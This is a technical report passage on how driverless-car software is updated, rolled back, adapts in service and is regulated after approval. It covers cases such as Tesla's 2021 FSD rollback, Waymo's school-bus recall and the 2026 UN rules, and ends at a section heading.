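For road data, a Bayesian argument can carry forward part of the record. Let each old mile count as a fraction $w$ of a new one, from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (equally relevant). If neither version has had a serious crash, and all crash rates seemed equally plausible at the start, there is a 95% probability that the new version's rate is below

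$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{w\,m_{\text{old}} + m_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose the old software has driven 50 million miles and the new software 1 million. The upper limit on the crash rate is then one per 17 million miles with $w = 1$, one per 2 million with $w = 0.1$, and one per 333,000 with $w = 0$. The limit depends almost entirely on $w$, which someone has to justify by other means.

A different Bayesian argument starts with the probability that the update made the software less safe. Suppose the old version had one serious crash per 20 million miles, and there is a 10% chance that the new one has them ten times as often. After a million miles without a serious crash, that chance is still about 7%, and after 10 million it is about 0.1%. The 10% is a guess too, but a company can compare it with how often its past releases made the software less safe.

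*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that Waymo combines tests of the new version with road data from earlier versions that "remain behaviorally relevant", and that confidence in the prediction depends on which data it uses. The paper gives no rule for the hard part, deciding when an old version is still relevant.

A more basic objection is that impact analysis assumes engineers can identify what changed and what did not. Retraining a network can alter millions of parameters, and listing them would not show which scenes the network now handles differently. On this view, a retrained network is a new component, and evidence gathered before retraining no longer applies to it.

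One way to avoid making the software worse is to keep each change small. Engineers can train only part of the network, or blend the old parameters with the new, as in the 2023 work on weight interpolation. This makes large shifts in behaviour less likely but does not rule them out.

*Where Did the Update Go?* proposes measuring whether an update changed the software's behaviour only where intended. Before training, the developers declare where the update should act, for example in scenes with smoke. Afterwards they run the old and new versions on unlabelled traffic and count disagreements outside that region. By the rule of three, finding none in 100,000 independent scenes would show with 95% confidence that the versions differ in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such scenes. The method can also cover a series of updates, but it cannot certify a change smaller than the rate at which a model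 disagrees with itself on repeated runs.

This answers the objection for ordinary traffic, where evidence is already plentiful, but much less so for rare scenes. For example, a sample with no overturned lorries cannot show whether the update changed how the car responds to one.

### Monitors and worn sensors

An update can also disrupt parts of the system that nobody changed. Some of the monitors described earlier compare a network's internal features with stored ones and raise an alarm when the distance between them exceeds a set threshold. Suppose 5% of ordinary scenes exceed that threshold. If retraining halves the size of all the features, the distances halve too, and the monitor may hardly ever raise an alarm. An engineer watching the alarm count could mistake this for an improvement.

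A monitor trained on the old model's mistakes is also worse at catching negative flips, because they were not in its training data. In the worked example, if the monitor catches 90% of the old version's 50 errors, 5 go undetected. If it then catches 90% of the 20 old errors that remain in the new version but only 30% of the 20 new ones, 16 go undetected. The new model is more accurate, but undetected errors have more than tripled. Engineers therefore have to reset the monitor's thresholds for each new model and test the two together.

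Worn sensors create a similar problem, because a new network may rely on fine detail that a pitted lens no longer provides. Testing may miss this, since test cars are often newer and better maintained than the rest of a fleet. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an updated model can still classify an image correctly but lose its resistance to small alterations of that image. That research concerns deliberate attacks, but scratches and dirt also alter images, and a test on clean images would not reveal the loss of resistance.

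The problem would barely show in the fleet average either, because doubling the crash rate of the 5% of cars with worn lidars would raise the average by only 5%. A company is more likely to find it by replaying recordings from its oldest cars before the release and including some of those cars in the first group to get the software.

### A vehicle that checks its own updates

From 2013 to 2019, a research group at the Technische Universität Braunschweig worked on moving some of these checks into the vehicle, so that a car could accept updates in the field without extensive laboratory tests of the whole system. According to the university, the German Research Foundation funded the project, Controlling Concurrent Change, and the computer engineer Rolf Ernst led it.

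*Automatisierung des Managements zukünftiger (Funktions-) Updates*, by Möstl, Schlatow and colleagues, describes a system in which every software component comes with a contract, a machine-readable statement of what the component needs and what it guarantees. A planner's contract might require a new list of objects every 100 milliseconds. When an update arrives, a program called the Multi-Change Controller works out possible ways to fit it into the system and runs admission tests on each. If a new perception component could take 120 milliseconds on the car's processor, that arrangement fails. According to Schlatow, Ernst and colleagues' description of their demonstration, the controller applies only changes that violate none of the contracts.

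These calculations hold only if the components behave as their contracts specify. The group therefore used an operating system that isolates components from one another, and added monitors for properties such as running time. The controller can reconfigure the monitors with each change so that their limits stay current.

The group's test vehicles were a 1:5 scale model and a full-size research car with four electric motors. The updatable functions included cruise control, steering feedback and stability control. In the full-size car, a central controller could switch off the computers running the new software if their behaviour deviated from that of proven controllers.

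Contracts work well for timing and memory, which engineers can calculate, but less well for perception, where Möstl and colleagues acknowledge that suitable performance measures are hard to formulate. A retrained detector could meet every deadline and still miss more pedestrians than before. Möstl, Nolte and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Concurrent Change*, later applied the approach to a perception system, covering safety and timing, but contracts can enforce only the requirements that engineers have been able to specify.

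Others have also worked on modular updates. *Multi-Partner Project*, by Nitsche, Uven and colleagues, presents UP2DATE4SDV, a European project on safe updates for cars whose functions depend mainly on software. Connected Automated Driving's *Newly selected project funded under the CCAM Partnership WP2024* describes a plan to separate applications into containers and automate the verification of each update.

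### Waymo's release criteria

For now, people approve driverless software before it reaches the cars. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states that the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant updates as to its first driverless release. Favarò and colleagues, who work at Waymo, list the twelve criteria for approval. One compares the predicted collision rate with that of human drivers and checks for regressions from earlier releases. Another limits improper stops and stranded cars. Others cover traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, known bugs and the monitoring of cars in service.

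The specialists responsible for each method report to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board decides whether and how to release the software. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, allow fewer miles in some cities than in others, and set how quickly cars receive the new version. During the first stages of the release, extra monitoring shows whether the cars perform as predicted.

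Waymo sets targets for the criteria before each review but does not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how large a regression it would accept. No criterion automatically outranks the rest, which leaves room for judgement. That is reasonable given how little any single test reveals, but it makes the decision hard to check from outside. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has been enough to block a release.

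A staged release limits the harm a bad update can do, but its early stages can miss the conditions that trigger a fault. A first stage in July will involve few school buses, and one in Phoenix will involve little snow. Small stages also cover too few miles to reveal rare faults.

### Tesla's 2021 rollback

In October 2021, Tesla released Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3, an update to its driver-assistance software, and withdrew it within a day. Tesla had already delayed the release because its tests found a "regression in some left turns at traffic lights" (Carscoops, 2021), but the tests missed another fault.

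NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives the chronology of a faulty Tesla update. Tesla released the software late on Saturday 23 October, and by the next morning drivers were reporting false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off collision warning and automatic emergency braking, reinstalled an earlier version of the software, or did both. Tesla found the cause that evening, tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

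The fault arose when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of its two chips was asleep. The connection between the chips could fail, making the neural networks that process video run less consistently. This sometimes produced false speeds for nearby vehicles, and the car braked when no collision was imminent. According to The Drive's *Tesla Pulls FSD Beta Update, Issues Quick Fix After Harsh Driver Feedback*, one Tesla reportedly braked for a phantom object and nearly hit another car, although its driver had not engaged Autopilot.

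A test that always started with the car fully awake would have missed this. NDTV (2021) reported that chief executive Elon Musk said it was impossible to test every hardware configuration in all conditions internally. He was right that there are many combinations, but waking from standby is an ordinary event for a parked car. Monitoring running times, as in the Braunschweig project, might have caught the irregular processing before it caused any braking.

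Tesla learned of the fault quickly because it was obvious to drivers. An update that made the cars brake too rarely could have gone unnoticed for much longer. Tesla could also switch off emergency braking for a day, whereas a robotaxi company would have to take its cars off the road to do the same.

A rollback also restores every fault that the update had fixed, and the old software may not work with newer maps or sensor settings. A rollback helps only after someone recognises the behaviour as a fault. Tesla deliberately introduced a "rolling stop" feature that let cars pass through some all-way stop junctions without stopping completely. It disabled the feature in early 2022, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*. A regression test would not have caught the feature if its requirements allowed a rolling stop.

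### Waymo's school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how an update can cause a fault in a part that nobody changed. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on too soon, according to NHTSA's recall report. The new predictions may well have been better on average.

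The software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, about a week before the first known event. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. Tesla's correction came about two days after its release. During those eight weeks, Waymo's cars received 12 citations but had no collisions linked to the fault.

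Waymo fixed the new version instead of returning to the old one. The recall report gives no reason. A rollback might have stopped the violations sooner, but it would also have removed any other improvements in the newer releases. Engineers also had to establish first that the August release was responsible.

It is still unclear whether the correction was enough. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. These incidents may have other causes, so the correction could have worked as designed while the cars still passed school buses. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

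## Systems that adapt or learn while in service

The updates in the previous section went through a company's release process before reaching the cars. A vehicle can also change itself while in service, and some production cars already do so in small ways. The possible changes range from correcting a camera's stored angle to retraining the neural network that steers the car. Larger changes make the original test results less informative about the car on the road.

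### What cars already change by themselves

| Kind of change | What the vehicle alters | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The stored angle or position of a sensor | Production cars |
| Retuning | Thresholds, driving preferences, or the statistics a network uses to rescale its data | Production cars, for driving preferences |
| Test-time adaptation | Some of a network's weights, to suit current conditions such as fog | Research only |
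| Continual learning | A network's weights, to add new skills over months | Research only, mostly on stored data |

Recalibration is routine. According to Tesla's *Calibrating Cameras*, a Model X typically has to drive 20 to 25 miles (32 to 40 km) to calibrate its cameras, and some features, including automatic emergency braking, are unavailable until then. Rivian, an American electric carmaker, describes a calibration process that runs continuously in the background.

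Kia's cruise control retunes itself by continuously learning the driver's habits, such as following distance, acceleration and reaction speed. According to the *Based on driving style* page of Kia's owner's manual, it learns only while the driver is driving. Hyundai, which belongs to the same group, announced this kind of cruise control in 2019. All of these are driver-assistance systems, so a person is there to notice if the car starts to follow too closely.

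Waymo describes its driver as "constantly learning". Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes this learning to a large shared model and a simulator, and the results reach the cars as software releases. For example, Waymo (2023) credited its latest software release with enabling the cars to drive in heavier fog. These statements don't rule out small adjustments inside the car, but none of them describes a robotaxi that changes its own network's weights on the road.

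### How test-time adaptation works

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which keep their internal values in a standard range. Such a layer takes a value $h$, subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$h' = \gamma\,\frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Suppose that in clear weather a value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and that a pedestrian's outline produces 18, two standard deviations above the mean. Fog lowers the mean to 6, the standard deviation to 2 and the outline's value to 10. Under the old statistics, the outline's value is now exactly average. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from recent images puts it two standard deviations above the mean again. This is retuning, because it does not change the learned weights.

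Test-time adaptation goes further and changes weights such as $\gamma$ and $\beta$. It has no labels to learn from, since nobody on the road tells the car what it is looking at, so it needs a substitute. One substitute is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a detector gives a probability $q$ that an object is a pedestrian, the entropy is

$$H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.6$ the entropy is 0.67, and at $q = 0.9$ it is 0.33. The software calculates a small change to the weights that would lower the entropy, makes that change and moves on to the next image. If the detector starts at 0.6, the change makes it more confident that it has found a pedestrian. But if it starts at 0.4, the same procedure lowers the entropy by moving $q$ towards zero, which makes the detector more confident that nobody is there.

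The other common substitute is a pseudo-label, an answer from a network that the software treats as if it were correct. To keep these answers steady, many methods use two copies of the network. *FogTTA* (2026), a method for detecting objects in fog, starts with a detector trained in clear weather. That detector becomes the "teacher", which also makes the predictions the car would use. A second copy, the "student", adapts to the foggy images. After each step, the software moves the teacher slightly towards the student:

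$$T(t) = a\,T(t-1) + (1-a)\,M(t)$$

Here $T$ is the teacher's weights, $M$ is the adapting student's weights, and $a$ is usually 0.999. At that value, one bad update moves the teacher only a thousandth of the way toward the student. But after $t$ updates, the original teacher's share of the weights has shrunk to $a^t$. Since $0.999^{693} \approx 0.5$, half of it is gone after about 693 updates. At ten updates a second, that takes 69 seconds, and after 12 minutes about 0.1% is left.

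In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) add a signal from the car's own motion. Their software reruns the planner on an earlier input and compares the car's predicted current position with its actual one. The software then adapts to reduce both the entropy of the perception outputs and the square of this position error.

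The method adjusts only a small fraction of a model's parameters, such as about 30,000 of the 132 million in UniAD, a well-known end-to-end driving model. Fang and colleagues report an average share of 0.11% across six models, but the share calculated from their own parameter counts is about 0.01%.

### Results in fog, rain, snow and darkness

A standard test starts with a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in good conditions. The network then has to label every pixel of images taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The score is the mean intersection over union. For each class, such as "road" or "person", it divides the area where the network's label and the true label overlap by the area that either of them covers, and then averages over the classes. A survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, gives these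 scores in per cent, over ten rounds of the four conditions:

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.2 | 40.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| Tent (lowers entropy) | 67.8 | 37.5 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| CoTTA (averaged teacher) | 71.5 | 42.8 | 62.5 | 60.2 |
| Hybrid-TTA (chooses how to adapt for each image) | 74.2 | 45.5 | 66.0 | 63.2 |

*Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) reports the best method in the table, with an average of 62.9%, compared with 56.7% without adaptation. The method adds about five or six points in every condition. That isn't enough to make driving in the dark safe, since the best adapted score at night is still far below the unadapted score in fog.

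Fang and colleagues measured how adaptation affects planning, using recorded drives from nuScenes with artificial disturbances added. Severe image noise raised UniAD's collision rate from 0.29% to 0.95%. Adaptation lowered it to 0.72%, which reversed about a third of the increase but left the rate 2.5 times as high as with clean images. Across six driving models in fog, adaptation recovered an average of 58% of the lost path accuracy but reversed only 23% of the increase in collisions. In snow, the figures were 26% and 20%, respectively.

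The method also takes 47 milliseconds per frame for UniAD, and about 20 on average, on Nvidia A800 data-centre processors. A car's own computer would probably be slower.

A more basic problem is that a person was driving in the recordings, so the car's actual position was independent evidence of where a competent driver would go. A car that follows its own planner ends up roughly at the planned position, so the position error can be small even if the plan was bad. The team also tried the method with the planner in control. In one simulated example, UniAD sideswiped a vehicle that cut in, while the adapted version completed the route without a collision.

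### Why long runs can end in collapse

Most of these tests are short, whereas a robotaxi may drive all day. Fang and colleagues, for example, reset the model after every nuScenes scene, which lasts about 20 seconds.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptation over longer periods. It used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects, on which an unadapted network was right 18.0% of the time. With an averaged teacher and one common type of pseudo-label training, accuracy rose to 27.3% on a single pass through the images. When the team repeated the sequence 20 times, average accuracy fell to 7.9%, well below the unadapted network's.

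The formula for the teacher explains the collapse. Written out in full, it is

$$T(n) = a^n T(0) + (1-a)\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{n-i} M(i)$$

As $n$ grows, the tested network $T(0)$ contributes less and less to the teacher, which becomes an average of its recent students. Those students learned from the teacher's outputs, including the wrong ones. If the teacher gets worse, its outputs therefore produce worse students, and averaging them in degrades the teacher further.

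Slower averaging only delays this. With $a = 0.9999$, CoTTA did better over 20 repetitions than with a teacher that never changed, but much worse over 100. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes how a collapsed network may eventually give the same few answers whatever the input.

The decline is milder on driving images. *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives results for each round of the fog, night, rain and snow test. Tent's score at night fell from 40.2% to 39.0% and then 37.8%. CoTTA's average stayed at 58.6%, so not every method declines, at least over three rounds.

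*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in three methods, including Tent, over 256 batches of small images. On noisy images, Tent's accuracy rose from 74.4% on the first pass to 76.4% on the second. But at ten updates a second, 256 updates would cover only about 26 seconds of driving. Maharana and colleagues report that on the same kind of images, Tent's error rate can exceed 50% after ten rounds, compared with 43.5% for a network that does not adapt.

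### Learning new skills without losing old ones

Continual learning is easier than test-time adaptation because it can use recordings of good driving as labels and run on company computers without tight time limits. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested it under these conditions in *ContinualDrive*.

The study updated two trained planners on seven groups of real driving scenes, one group after another. One variant retrained every weight. Another froze the planner and trained only small add-on layers. A third did the same but also used replay, which mixes a few stored scenes from earlier groups into the training. The planners then drove in simulation and were scored from 0 to 1 on factors such as collisions, staying on the road and making progress.

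| | Diffusion Planner, first order | Diffusion Planner, reverse order | PlanTF, first order | PlanTF, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| All weights retrained | 0.538 | 0.679 | 0.258 | 0.364 |
| Add-on layers only | 0.318 | 0.776 | 0.378 | 0.454 |
| Add-on layers with replay | 0.828 | 0.786 | 0.454 | 0.482 |

None of the 24 main runs measurably improved on the planner the team had started with. The 0.828 in the table could be due to chance, and that version too scored slightly below the original on a panel more than ten times as large. Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss but produced no gain. The result applies to two planners and one training recipe, and the main test could detect only large differences. Still, if updates made with good labels and no time pressure can make a planner worse, improving one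 from unlabelled data while the car is driving is harder.

The averages also hide forgotten cases. Before the updates, Diffusion Planner passed 48 of 56 test scenarios. At the end of the first order, it failed 28 of those 48 with add-on layers alone and one with replay.

Replay also reduced forgetting in other studies but did not eliminate it. In *H2C*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used replay for software that predicts other vehicles' paths and reduced forgetting by 22.71% on average. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that handling hard cases with an add-on to the planner caused 41% less forgetting than full retraining. Skills for rare situations are the most likely to be forgotten, because a car may not meet an overturned lorry for years and has no fresh examples to learn from.

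### How adaptation can hide a fault

Even a simple form of adaptation can cause a monitor to miss a fault. Suppose a loose camera turns by 0.01 degrees a day, and a monitor raises an alarm when the camera's measured angle differs from its normal value, or baseline, by more than 0.3 degrees. To allow for temperature and load, the designers let the baseline follow the measurements with a time constant of ten days, so it closes about a tenth of the gap each day. The gap then levels off at about 0.1 degrees, and the monitor never raises an alarm, however far the camera turns at that rate.

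For a drift rate $r$ and a time constant $\tau$, the difference after $t$ days is

$$\rho(t) = r\tau\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

It can never exceed $r\tau$, here 0.1 degrees, however far the camera turns:

| Day | True error | Baseline | Difference the monitor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10° | 0.04° | 0.06° |
| 30 | 0.30° | 0.20° | 0.10° |
| 60 | 0.60° | 0.50° | 0.10° |
| 100 | 1.00° | 0.90° | 0.10° |

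The alarm would have gone off on day 30 if the baseline had been fixed. Because the baseline moves, the alarm never goes off, even though the camera is one degree out of alignment by day 100, an error of about half a lane's width at 100 metres.

The cumulative test described earlier does better, because a lasting difference of 0.1 degrees adds up. With the same settings, and ignoring random variation, it would raise an alarm after about 25 days. But if the baseline adapted with a time constant of one day, the difference would settle at 0.01 degrees, and the test would take more than a year on average to raise an alarm, by which time the error would be several degrees.

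Good recalibration avoids the position error by measuring the camera's true angle and correcting for it. The danger is that software may adjust the monitor's baseline without correcting the positions, or recalibrate against a reference that has moved.

The remedy is to keep a second, fixed baseline, such as the angle measured at the factory or at the last workshop visit. A limit of 0.3 degrees on the total correction since that measurement would have stopped the moving baseline on about day 40. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* describes a related check from development, which compares steering calibrations made from short periods of driving with a reference value based on several hours of data.

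### When every car runs a different model

Once a car changes its own network weights, its safety case no longer describes the software it is running. Maharana and colleagues point out that an adapting network can lose the ability to generalise that its developers validated before release.

Cars would also diverge from one another, since a robotaxi working in coastal fog would adapt differently from one working in the desert. Even the same experience can produce different results if it comes in a different order. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Diffusion Planner with add-on layers alone ended at 0.318 or 0.776 depending only on the order of the same seven groups of scenes.

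Divergence between cars' models weakens the fleet statistics companies rely on. If 1,000 identical cars each drive 50,000 miles without a serious crash, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their crash rate at about one per 17 million miles. If each car runs its own model and counts only its own record, the limit is about one per 17,000 miles. The appropriate limit is somewhere between these two, because the models share a starting point. A faulty update would also be harder to trace, since no shared version number would identify the affected cars.

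An adapting car also gives attackers a new target. Maharana and colleagues warn that an adversary could design inputs that corrupt the model and make it later fail on ordinary ones. For example, someone could put up a misleading poster outside a depot, where hundreds of robotaxis would pass it every day. The poster could corrupt the model over many passes, even if no single pass caused a visible mistake.

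After a crash, investigators would need the exact weights in use at that moment, because replaying the sensor data through the released version could show correct behaviour that the adapted version no longer had. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) argues that authorities should guarantee that people can explain AI systems' decisions, "even more so" for self-learning tools.

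### Safeguards

The obvious safeguard is to limit how far the parameters can move. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, does this for values it estimates while driving. *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd* restricts the estimated roll angle to between −10 and 10 degrees and prevents a steering offset from changing faster than 20 degrees a second. A rate limit stops sudden jumps but not a slow drift of, say, 0.01 degrees a day.

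Fang and colleagues' limit has a similar gap. They keep each adapted parameter within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values, but the average moves a fifth of the way to the new value at each update. A parameter pushed in the same direction every time could therefore move by 0.001 per update, or by 1 after 1,000 updates, which takes less than two minutes at ten updates a second. That would be a large change for the scale $\gamma$, which usually starts training at 1. The team acknowledges that it sets no limit relative to the original weights. Limiting each parameter's distance from its tested value would close the gap, although a small change in parameters can still cause a large change in driving.

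Sójka and colleagues propose a frozen reference, in which the teacher keeps its original weights (equivalent to setting $a = 1$) and only the student adapts. In the ImageNet-C experiment, this raised accuracy over 20 repetitions from 7.9% to 31.3%. In 40 long tests of four existing methods, accuracy fell at least one percentage point below that of the unadapted network in 21 tests with an averaged teacher, but in only three with a frozen one. Freezing the teacher also stopped the negative flip rate, measured against the original network, from growing.

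The drawback of a frozen teacher is that the student can't move far from it. CoTTA reached 52.8% in one of the long ImageNet-C tests with its usual averaged teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. This is probably a good trade-off for a car, because a smaller gain in fog matters less than a collapse in performance on the motorway.

Software can also check each change before accepting it. In Fang and colleagues' method, the software keeps new weights only if they predict the car's recent position better than the old ones. Under severe noise, UniAD's collision rate was 0.96% without this check, slightly worse than with no adaptation, and 0.72% with it. But passing the check does not make an update safe. When the team removed entropy from the training signal and kept the check, the planned paths became more accurate, but the collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%.

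Li and colleagues found the same mismatch on a larger scale. The updated PlanTF drove worse in simulation than the original in all 12 runs, even though it matched recorded human paths better in 6 of them. A car that accepted any update that improved this match would have accepted half of these updates.

A more demanding check is to test the adapted model on stored, labelled scenes while the car is parked. At 50 milliseconds each, 10,000 scenes would take about eight minutes. If the model showed no new failures and the scenes were a fair sample, its rate of new failures would be below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Doing this every night would amount to releasing new software nightly to a single car without human review.

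*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that works while the model keeps changing. It estimates the error rate from the model's uncertainty and raises an alarm when the average estimate since the start is clearly higher than the original model's error rate plus a tolerance, usually 5 percentage points. The monitor resets its uncertainty threshold for each new version of the model, using 1,000 stored examples with known labels.

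In image tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the monitor detected severe noise within 25 steps. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving the same answer to every input. But the average includes all earlier steps, so it changes slowly. If a model runs normally for 9,000 steps and its error rate then jumps by 50 points, the average needs another 1,000 steps to rise by 5 points. The researchers acknowledge that this delay may be too long where late detection has serious consequences, as it would in a car.

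Resetting the model removes all accumulated errors. Tesla uses this approach for camera calibration. According to Tesla's *Vehicle Cameras and Autopilot*, a mechanic who moves or replaces an external camera must clear its calibration data to reduce the risk of unwanted Autopilot behaviour. The car must then cover up to 100 miles (160 km) under manual control while the cameras recalibrate.

Resetting the network weights at the start of every trip would limit errors to a few hours and give investigators a known starting point. Lim and colleagues object that resetting everything on a fixed schedule throws away useful knowledge, so they reset only parts of the network, when the risk of collapse is high. This keeps more of what the car has learned but makes its state harder to predict.

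Logging is easier when the car changes few of its network's parameters. The 30,000 parameters that change in UniAD take up about 120 kilobytes, so saving them ten times a second would need 4.4 gigabytes of storage an hour. Saving the whole network at that rate would need more than 4,000 times as much storage.

### The case for letting a car adapt

A system whose weights are fixed can also become unsafe. UniAD's collision rate more than tripled under severe noise, even though its weights did not change. In a deployed system, a fix may have to wait weeks for the company's next release.

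Adaptation has the clearest advantage when a change is both sudden and unforeseen. Fog can arrive in minutes, faster than any release, but developers can train for it in advance. A new kind of delivery robot is harder to foresee, but it spreads slowly enough for an ordinary update. However, nobody has tested how the car adapts to a sudden, unforeseen change, and a driverless car can usually slow down or stop instead. Schirmer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the technique, call it a temporary solution that extends a model's life until it needs retraining.

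Current evidence supports recalibration that uses a fixed reference and limits the total correction. The evidence for changing the weights of a network that controls a driverless car is much weaker, because most of the gains come from short tests on recorded data, while most of the failures appear when tests run longer.

A car could still make use of adaptation by running an adapting copy of its model in shadow mode, without giving that copy control, and sending the company the scenes in which the copy and the tested version disagree. Engineers could then retrain and test the model before release, much as EvoEye's developers retrain their monitor in a simulator, although this would not help a car with fog it is already driving through.

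## What regulators require after approval

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority examines a new type of car before it goes on sale and then checks that the factory keeps building it the same way. This process suits brakes and headlamps better than driving software, so newer rules add duties for the years after approval. Of these, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) have the widest reach. A UNECE forum on vehicle rules adopted both on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

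### Two UN rules with different legal force

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement on type approval. An authority in one member country examines the vehicle type and issues a certificate, which other members that apply the regulation accept. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. GTR 26 binds manufacturers only after a country writes it into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so must notify the forum in writing and explain why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

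Regulation 185 is not yet in force either. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July, and it becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The likely date is therefore about 30 January 2027. UN News reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure is slower.

### Four linked duties

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January 2026 draft of GTR 26, describes what manufacturers must do. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development through to use on the road, with regular internal and external audits. It must also write a safety case. Once its cars are in service, it must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events, report those events to the authorities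 and revise its list of hazards based on what it learns. Each car must carry a data recorder that investigators can read in a standard format.

Suppose a manufacturer claims in its safety case that its cars detect a blocked lidar within 10 seconds and then slow down. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer has to check whether they do. If some cars take a minute, it has to investigate, report the problem if it is serious enough, and correct either the cars or the claim. After a crash, the car's data recorder should help investigators establish what the system was doing.

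The manufacturer would choose the 10-second figure in this example. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements, and its driving rules are general, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". According to UN News, the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises UN vehicle documents, reports that a July 2026 proposal for the accompanying guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they define and apply that comparison.

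### Which declines a manufacturer has to report

Manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. An annex lists the types of occurrence, and a separate guidance document explains how to interpret them. The guidance is especially important for slow declines, which are harder to define than crashes. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). That would be about two months after Regulation 185 takes effect.

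Under a UNECE working group's proposal for this guidance, a reportable performance problem includes a degradation that affects how the system drives within its operational design domain (ODD) and exceeds expected variation or an acceptable level. That could cover an ageing lidar, but someone has to decide how much ageing is acceptable. If one company accepts a 5% loss of range and a rival accepts 25%, only the first would report a loss of 15%. The proposal also deletes a reference to reductions in safety margins from the explanation. Such reductions are a useful early sign of a problem, because a car can pass pedestrians more and more closely without crashing.

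Another UNECE proposal lists systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements as an example of reportable non-compliance. Repeatedly driving past stopped school buses would presumably qualify, even if the car never hit anyone.

Failing to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition, is also reportable. However, the standards body SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the text requires no report when a car reaches this condition in an unsafe location or conflicts with other traffic on the way, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A car that lost its forward sensors and stopped in the fast lane could therefore count as a success. The working group agreed in July to return to cases in which the stopping place contributes to a collision.

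The treatment of repairs has a similar gap. A UNECE proposal changes an example of a reportable maintenance problem from hardware that does not meet safety specifications to failure to follow the manufacturer's repair instructions. Both can degrade a sensor. A mechanic might follow every instruction and still fit an aftermarket bumper that weakens the radar signal. The examples are not a complete list, so a company could still report the bumper, but the new wording makes it less obvious that the bumper is reportable.

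Regulators are also looking for measurements that would reveal a decline in performance before it causes crashes. The European Commission tested two candidates on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of everyday driving. It measured how well each distinguished crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead had an AUROC of 88.3%, and time to collision 83.2%. These results are promising for such simple measures, but the recordings are of human drivers, who make different mistakes from software. Crashes are also so rare that most of the events flagged by a measure with this accuracy would be normal driving, so it would be more useful for following a trend across a fleet than for judging a single event.

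### How authorities approve software updates

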